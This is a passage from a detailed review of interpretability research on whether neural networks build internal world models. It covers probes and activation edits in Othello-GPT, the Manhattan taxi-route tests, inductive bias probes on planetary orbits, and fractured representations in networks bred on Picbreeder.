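Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) was between 0.69 and 0.97 for the pairs they tested. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide, which seems too generous. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves between 15% and 38% of the time. Different networks can also learn the same code even when it differs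 from the true state, as the wandering disc showed. The replication is convincing for legal moves but much less so for the board.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer of the synthetic version, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

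Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. The best of these probes classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas linear probes for colour never got above about 75%.

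The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product m × t, where m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 otherwise, and t is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, just as it could not recover the disc's colour from its side and the product of side and colour in the two-bit example. It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 46% of squares are empty, averaged over a game, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colours of the discs would score about 73%, which is close to what the linear colour probes achieved.

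So the linear colour probes failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They also found attention heads that fit the description in terms of "mine" and "yours". These heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the sequence, attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on networks trained on a mixture of games with different rules, though less accurately than on networks trained on one game.

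### Changing the board and watching the moves

If the probe decodes a white disc on E6, a researcher can change the activations until it decodes a black one, then run the remaining layers and see which moves the network now ranks highest. If the altered board has N legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N plus the number of legal moves missing from the top N.

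Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested such edits on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. Judged against the altered boards, the unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable set and 2.59 for the unreachable set. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for unreachable boards is more impressive because no game in the training data could have contained those boards or the moves that follow from them.

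A change at a single layer often does not last. In one example from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the probe at the next layer decoded the original colour again, because later layers also use information that the edit left unchanged. They therefore repeated the edit at each subsequent layer, adjusting the activations by gradient descent each time.

Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a vector addition, which is called steering when applied to a language model. They took the direction that the linear probe uses for "mine", multiplied it by a constant and added it to the activations at each layer. This edit left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without editing. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. These results show that the probes' directions affect the network's output.

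### When a probe does the work itself

The original Othello result relied on nonlinear probes, but a powerful enough probe could work out the board from activations that held only a compressed copy of the move list. This is a common objection to flexible probes, and in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed because of it.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses randomised labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is labelling words with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

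On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on accuracy alone. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but a selectivity of 31.4, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise their labels.

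Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent. According to Barez and colleagues, it leaves open whether the probe relied on the property or on something else. The test also assumes that the representation contains nothing that helps with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one, although it ranked as the most selective probe in the paper's other tests.

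For Othello, the untrained network partly answers Mitchell's objection. It also carries some information about the moves, but nonlinear probes could make little use of that information. The linear probes, which Mitchell calls impressive, are a better answer because they can't simulate a game.

It could still score well without any information about flipped discs, because many discs keep the colour they started with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far that goes. Garg's baseline knows which player placed each disc and how long ago, but never flips one. It got 80% of squares right for black, white and empty, more than the 74% of Garg's linear colour probe. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. Since the moves fully determine the board, a perfect score is possible, and the share of the remaining gap that the probe closed is

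(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.92

So most of what was left to explain, namely the effect of flips, is linearly readable from the network.

### What it takes to use a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's basic definition of a world model requires only a simple readout, such as a linear probe. Their further conditions rule out trivial cases and test whether the network uses the model. In Othello, the world model M is the board.

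Their first extra condition is that the network *learned* M, meaning that no equally simple function gives M directly from the data. Whether an Othello square is occupied fails this condition, because discs never leave the board and occupancy is therefore a linear function of the move list. Whose disc it is depends on the flips, and this is the part that Garg's comparison supports.

M must also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function recovers it from the output. Finding the board inside a network trained to print it would be unsurprising. But Othello-GPT outputs only probabilities for the next move, and many different boards allow the same moves.

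The third condition, which makes M *causal*, is that M determines some varying aspect of the output. Here that aspect is the set of moves the network rates as legal, which should match the moves that the rules of Othello allow on the decoded board. The edits test this on boards that never appeared in the data, and the two sets matched with about one error per ten cases.

This condition concerns only one aspect of the output, so the network could also have other mechanisms, and Nanda and colleagues found signs of some. From about the middle of the game, the network's top-rated moves are sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe gets the whole board right, and this becomes more common towards the end. Few empty squares are left by then, and most are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits still work in this phase, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11,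 so the shortcut does not seem to replace the board representation.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg chose to look inside the network. They point out that a program with a large enough lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. A different approach ignores the activations and examines only which continuations a network accepts.

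### Different histories, same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states, where each token either leads from one state to another or is invalid. Board games and driving through a city by compass directions both fit this description. Their tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The theorem states that the smallest machine that can follow such a world has one state for each group of equivalent histories.

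On a street grid, "east, north" and "north, east" usually lead to the same corner. The same routes are then possible after either, so a network that has recovered the map should treat the two sequences alike. If two sequences end at different corners, some continuation must be possible after one but not the other, though the difference may only appear several turns later.

For this reason, testing only the next step can be badly misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh keeps no record of the board, yet it is right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

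Their two scores look further ahead:

- Compression takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one history and checks that the network also accepts them after the other, which means giving each step a probability above 1%. A single rejected step counts as a failure.
- Distinction takes two histories that lead to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the network separates correctly. Precision is the share of the network's own separations that are correct.

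### The streets of Manhattan

To try out the scores, Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and took pick-up and drop-off points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks between the two points.

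All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predicted turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

The other tests gave different results. In the detour test, the researchers let a network choose the turns on a route but occasionally replaced its choice with another legal turn, always leaving a possible route to the destination. In Othello, a detour replaces a move. The table shows the share of routes or Othello games that remained valid throughout.

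| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
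| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm keeps the intersections in their true places and uses real streets wherever it can. It adds a false street only when a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, choosing the street that best fits the rest of the route. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and long flyovers across the city. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes can't be explained as random errors added to a correct map.

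The random-walk network is the hardest case to judge. The correct intersection can be decoded from its activations 99% of the time, and the network handles detours even when half of its turns are replaced, yet it fails the compression test for half of the states. This is partly because the test is strict. If continuations average 50 turns, 30 of them contain 1,500 turns, and a disagreement at about one turn in 2,200 would be enough to produce a score of 0.5, assuming disagreements are independent. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the network scored 100%. A score of 0.5 is therefore consistent with a network that is nearly right almost everywhere, although the false streets show that its remaining errors are systematic.

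Distinction recall is a harsh test for the other two networks for a different reason. A network trained only on shortest routes isn't rewarded for giving a legal but roundabout turn even a 1% probability, so it can reject many valid continuations and still be an ideal predictor of its data. This doesn't explain the failures on detours, where a driver with a map would find another route.

### Random games and championship games

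The two Othello networks differ just as sharply. The synthetic version passes every test in the table. When two openings lead to the same board, the championship version almost never treats them the same way. If each move has a 1% chance of being a detour, about 45% of 60-move games will contain at least one. Since 34% of the championship version's games became invalid, most games with a detour must have failed.

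Li, Hopkins and colleagues had already found a difference with their probes, though it looks small in accuracy per square. Their best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% on the championship version, or about six wrong squares on an average board, and 1.7% on the synthetic version, or about one. Othello moves depend on exact lines of discs, so six wrong squares are enough to change which moves are legal.

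Expert games contain fewer kinds of position than random games, but the championship collection is also more than a hundred times smaller than the synthetic one, so comparing models trained on the two does not establish that random play teaches the rules and expert play teaches habits. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that size matters a great deal. Their GPT-2, without earlier training on language, predicted illegal moves 13.6% of the time after training on 200,000 synthetic games and 5.6% after roughly 130,000 championship games, so random games had no advantage on this measure at comparable sizes. The error almost vanished only with millions of synthetic games.

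The Manhattan networks provide better evidence that variety matters. The networks trained on traffic routes and on random walks had the same 1.5-billion-parameter architecture, but the first was trained on 31 million sequences and the second on 91 million. Tripling the traffic data would probably not have closed the gap between them, because the traffic network already had about ten times as many sequences as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did no better in most columns of the table. However, no experiment here varied only the kind of route.

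### Many local rules or one board

Othello-GPT passes the test, but it may not work the way a person would. In 2024, a group of student researchers argued in a blog post that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell describes one of their examples, a neuron whose activation represents this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Such rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board.

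Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such neurons systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move to the empty square legal.

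They then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the cases where their pattern made it legal, so the network must have other ways to predict it.

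Mitchell compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted planetary positions through an accumulation of special cases, and doubts that the network has an abstract model. One of Mitchell's reasons is that it could not easily adapt to a board of 10 by 10 squares. This seems a poor way to separate the two readings, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail however neat its board was. (A later method, the inductive bias probe, tests more directly what a network carries over to new tasks.)

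The two readings also answer partly different questions. Probes and edits test what information the network has at a given layer, while the heuristics describe how it computes that information and what it does next. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so the network can't replay the game one move at a time and has to work out the flips more in parallel. It could plausibly do this with a large collection of local rules.

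The step from the board to the legal moves is local even in the official rules. Across all playable squares, directions and numbers of trapped discs, 960 line patterns can make a move legal. A programmer would write them as one short loop, but a layer with 2,048 neurons has room to store them separately. Finding neurons for individual lines is therefore compatible with the network representing the board, which those neurons need as input.

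A network with only rules for familiar positions should fail on unfamiliar ones, but the synthetic version does not. Edits work even on boards that no game can reach, and its games stay valid when half of its moves are replaced with others. The evidence therefore favours the view that it has a single internal board, which many local rules build and read. The championship version is much closer to what Mitchell fears. Its board is wrong in several places, and its predictions hold up only while play stays close to its training data.

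## Planetary orbits: what a predictive model carries over to new tasks

The synthetic Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board helps it predict moves, the task it was trained on. Whether a network would also rely on such a model when it learns a new task is a separate question. The classic comparison is between Kepler's laws and Newton's. Kepler's laws describe planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and they predict where a planet will be. Newton's laws predict the same positions, but they also give the forces involved and apply to problems that have nothing to do with planets.

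In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned the Newtonian laws that explain them. Three of them had also worked on the Manhattan study. Their new test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task, rather than examining its activations.

### How the inductive bias probe works

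A few examples are compatible with many functions, and a learner's inductive bias determines which one it settles on. A world model narrows the choice to functions that depend only on the state. A network that has learned the world model should therefore favour those functions. The probe tests this in four steps:

1. The researchers postulate a world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input x. In Othello, φ turns a list of moves into a board.
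2. They generate many small datasets D in which the output depends only on the state, for example by flipping a coin to label each state 0 or 1.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continue its training on the new examples. The result is a prediction function m_D.
4. They run all the copies on the same held-out inputs and compare the predictions in pairs.

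Accuracy would be a poor score here, because the world model allows either label for a state that the dataset lacks. Vafa and colleagues use two other scores:

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction ("respecting state"). D-IB measures how often two inputs in different states get different predictions ("distinguishing state").

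As an example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line, and each token moves it one step to the right (R) or leaves it where it is (S). The inputs R and RS both end at position 2, and RR and RRS both end at position 3. Each dataset gives the labels of R and RRS only, and two coin flips make four equally likely datasets. A learner that goes by position gives RS the same label as R. A learner that goes by the last token gives RS the same label as RRS. Scoring all four inputs gives these values:

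| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the last token | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first learner's D-IB is only 0.5 because two coin flips agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. R-IB and D-IB have to be read together, because a learner that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random distinguishes states as often as the ideal learner does.

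The states of a solar system are continuous, so exact matches are not useful. Vafa and colleagues instead measure the average squared difference between the predictions for two inputs, E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]. They compare it with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from equivalent datasets. If the network extrapolates like the oracle, plotting the network's values against the oracle's gives a 45-degree line.

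### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated the bins as tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between weekly observations, so even repeating the last position would have scored about 0.998, measured against each orbit's mean. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

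For the probe, they fine-tuned the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were a linear function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the observations. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had magnitude 1. This cancels out the planet's mass, so the correct force vector points at the sun and shrinks with the square of the distance. The network predicted these vectors poorly, whereas an oracle that averaged the two nearest labelled states did well.

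In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance r. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

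Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is too strong, because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the search returns whichever formula happens to fit each sample.

The oracle also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The mass could not be inferred from the positions given to the network, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by adding two labelled observations from each test system to the training set. They also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal their masses. The fitted law was then F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance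 but is still wrong.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The other two test domains have a finite number of states, so the two basic scores apply. One is a walker on a line, like the one above but also able to step left. The networks scored well on short lines and worse as Vafa and colleagues lengthened them from two positions to five. The other is Othello, where the top-rated moves of all five pretrained networks were legal more than 99% of the time. The table compares each network before and after pretraining on Othello games. The last column gives its accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task, deciding whether the board has more black or white discs.

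| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.755 → 0.792 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.786 → 0.901 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.754 → 0.956 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 0.816 → 0.937 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 0.821 → 0.970 |

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They also split D-IB in two, and the transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The other four networks also scored higher for boards with different legal moves, both in Othello and on the line.

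Such a bias would make sense for a network trained only to predict moves. But the bias is only partial, since the networks still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could explain some of the gap.

The evidence that higher probe scores predict better transfer is much weaker than the paper suggests. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three simple functions of the board and reported "unsigned" correlations between the results and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). For accuracy, these were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. When recalculated from the published scores, all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. The untrained RNN is an extreme outlier, but without it the correlations are still between −0.43 and −0.55. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy (0.53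 to 0.77). However, pretraining tends to raise both, so data from only ten networks can't establish that one explains the other.

The transformer is the clearest counterexample. Pretraining did not improve either of its probe scores, but it raised accuracy on the majority task from 75% to 96%, so it must have carried over something useful about the board.

This also helps reconcile the low scores with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board. A network's activations can contain the board alongside other information, such as the order of the moves. Fine-tuning on only 100 arbitrary labels can use any of this information, and nothing in the earlier training indicates that new tasks will depend on the board alone.

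### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the failure on orbits may come from the test. They trained linear probes on networks whose weights were kept fixed and recovered the inverse-square relationship with a correlation above 0.90. Fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas above that contain a mass but no distance.

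The two methods measure different things, however. A linear probe shows only that a network contains information about the force, whereas a network fails the inductive bias probe if it discards that information while learning from a few examples. Internò and colleagues therefore show only that failing the inductive bias probe does not mean the information is absent.

### Three built-in assumptions

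In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the design of the original network. They made three changes, each of which built a general assumption about the physical world into the transformer.

**Nearby positions should look similar.** The 7,000 bins begin with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In experiments on simple sine waves with V bins and D training tokens, Liu and colleagues found that

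1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers avoids the problem.

Vafa and colleagues found that continuous coordinates worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to accumulating errors, which could send a planet's generated path into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the input positions during training so that the network learned to correct for imperfect inputs. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested.

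**The next position should depend only on the recent past.** Newton's law determines acceleration, so for a short time step Δt, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one:

r_{i+1} ≈ 2r_i − r_{i−1} − GM Δt² r_i/|r_i|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun, whose mass is M (G is the gravitational constant). Liu and colleagues imposed this assumption by limiting the network's context, the number of past positions it can use. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes:

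| Positions in the context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate scores.

The probes show that context length changes which quantities are easiest to read, but they are weaker evidence that one network calculates forces and the other fits ellipses. By the formula above, the force is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions, so any accurate network that keeps the last two positions readable will score fairly well on the force's components. This can't explain the whole result, because the approximation breaks down when a planet passes close to the sun, and the strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions.

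Liu and colleagues also did not edit the force or the ellipse in the activations to see whether the predictions changed to match. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show why such a test matters. They trained a network to predict the next state of an orbiting body, and a linear probe recovered the body's energy with an R² of 0.80. But when they replaced the energy component with that of another state, the prediction did not change to match. A network is more likely to use force than energy, since the next position depends directly on force, but only an edit could confirm this. Researchers have made such an edit in a transformer that uses the matrix exponential to predict a swinging oscillator, according to a research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. When they edited the matrix exponential in the transformer's hidden state, the predictions changed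 as the formula implies.

### Prediction or particular design choices

The two orbit papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues used one planet, a fixed sun, a single time step and the same value of GM. The force per unit of mass then depends only on position, so their Newtonian network may have learned the pull of one sun and not a law that covers others. In the original data the sun's mass varies, so two positions would not be enough to predict a third. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so it remains unknown whether the Newtonian one would do better on new tasks.

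Still, their results are good evidence against blaming prediction itself, because all their networks learned by predicting the next position, yet what the probes found depended on the context length. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, provide more direct evidence, because they kept the bins and next-token prediction and then fine-tuned on forces. They measured the cosine between predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when the two match exactly. Giving the network positions relative to the star, and adding a training term that links changes in its representation to each body's movement, raised the average cosine from 0.337 to 0.544. The improvement is partial and comes from a single pretraining run of each network.

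The long-context network made smaller errors than the short-context, Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant rejecting the Newtonian one. The researchers had to withhold useful data to get the Newtonian result, and they chose to do so because they already knew that Newton's law is local in time.

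Vafa leaves open the possibility that prediction could be enough. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he describes the question as whether models have made the leap to world models "so far", not whether they are capable of it.

### A correct model in other terms

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu objects that "world models are not unique". People can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and a network that predicts orbits by continuing ellipses also has a valid model of planetary motion. On this view, the network had learned one correct theory, but the original experiment tested it for another.

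The objection has little force against the basic version of the probe. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so it makes no difference whether a network represents Othello discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, also define a faithful world model without fixing its coordinates. Their definition requires that different states have different representations, and that predicting the next representation gives the same result as encoding the actual next state. When they passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, linear probes did badly, as they do on the twisted code. The objection therefore applies more to linear probes like those of Liu and colleagues than to the two scores.

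The continuous version used for orbits is more vulnerable. If the sun's mass is known, the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. A Keplerian and a Newtonian network would therefore distinguish the same states, and differ only in which functions of those states are easy to learn. Vafa and colleagues used linear functions of positions, velocities and masses, which favours Newton's choice of variables.

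But this doesn't explain the poor force arrows. After scaling, the correct arrow depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun, which a Keplerian model also needs. There is also no direct evidence that the original network was Keplerian. Liu and colleagues found the ellipse parameters in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates instead of bins, and they attribute the original network's failure to its lack of a good map of space.

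Liu suggests training on more varied tasks if the aim is a Newtonian model. This agrees with the theorem on low-degree bias, where a shared representation helps only across many tasks. Ellipses don't help predict chaotic systems, but Newton's laws cover those as well as planets, so a network trained on both would benefit from representing forces.

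## How the training objective and training route change what is learned

The short-context and long-context orbit networks differed in accuracy and in what probes could decode from them. A stricter comparison uses networks that give the same outputs but learned them in different ways, so any difference between them must be internal.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of this kind. Each network draws a single picture one pixel at a time, taking the pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its hue, saturation and brightness. A researcher can also draw any neuron inside the network as a picture by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there.

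One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and the site produced the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the networks behind them and sometimes adding neurons. The process had no fixed target, and its results included a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The other network learned the finished picture by gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts weights in small steps. It had the same layered architecture as the bred network but started from random weights. After 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels, its picture looked the same as the bred network's.

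The bred skull network and its trained copy differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy's internal patterns are irregular, and symmetry appears only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time, in steps, and redrew the picture at each step. In the bred skull network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the bred apple network, changing one weight swung the stem around the top. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry or distorted the picture. The paper shows selected sweeps, but all of them are public.

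They call the copies' representations fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate computations for the two halves of a face. It is entangled if things that should vary independently change together, as when a weight that resizes the apple also alters its stem. The opposite ideal is a "unified factored representation". According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations even when the output is perfect.

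A representation can look disorderly only because a researcher examines it along the wrong axes, as with the rotated code of the disc. Kumar and colleagues therefore replotted the activations of the trained skull network along the directions in which they vary most, but the representation looked only slightly more orderly. Changing weights in random directions showed the same contrast between the two networks. Copies built only from standard units also had fractured representations.

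However, the weight test favours the bred networks. Picbreeder changes weights and keeps the results people like, so networks whose weights produce sensible changes are likely to leave more descendants. Gradient descent on one picture doesn't reward this. A single picture of a skull also contains no information about how its jaw moves, so the mouth weight reflects the breeders' choices rather than something the copy failed to find in its data. The missing symmetry is more informative, because the symmetry was present in the pixels.

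### Consequences and causes

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects later learning. Their simplest example is the function |x|, which a hand-built network can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They trained the network on positive x only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small stages and raising it back, and measured the error on negative x after 20 cycles. The second term is zero for positive inputs, so this training can change the output for negative inputs only through weights that both terms share. The hand-built network forgot much less than networks that had learned |x| from examples.

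The bred pictures gave a similar result. After 30 cycles of training on the area around the mouth, the bred skull had kept the rest of its face, while the trained copy had visibly degraded. But when the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both networks forgot badly. Ordinary trained networks forgot much less when the new task only rescaled the whole function, which any network can do by adjusting its last set of weights. A tidy representation therefore protects old knowledge only against changes that fit the way it is organised. Lehman and Stanley also point out that between −1 and 1, |x| is indistinguishable from one period of a repeating triangle wave. A network could be perfectly unified around either, and the data don't determine which is right.

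The bred networks differ from the trained ones in several ways, including human selection, gradual growth from small networks and the lack of a target. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, an earlier paper by Woolley and Stanley that Kumar and colleagues cite, used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm but gave it existing pictures as targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original bred networks. This suggests that the target causes fracture more than the algorithm does, although network size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

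Gradient descent can also produce more regular representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first network for whatever the second could not reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture with much more regular internal activations. Because the penalty directly rewards regularity, this result alone is little evidence that the representation is better. Stronger evidence comes from an arithmetic test, in which a small transformer learning division modulo 97 needed about a twelfth as many steps to solve problems it had not seen, not counting the work of training the second network. Architecture also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), which uses the same three pictures for reference, reports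 that reusable, interpretable parts emerge within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

### From one picture to a large model

Kumar and colleagues extend their result to large language models only tentatively, writing that fracture in such a model is "at least theoretically possible". They offer examples of uneven behaviour as hints. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but got the sum wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but could not draw an ape's hand with one.

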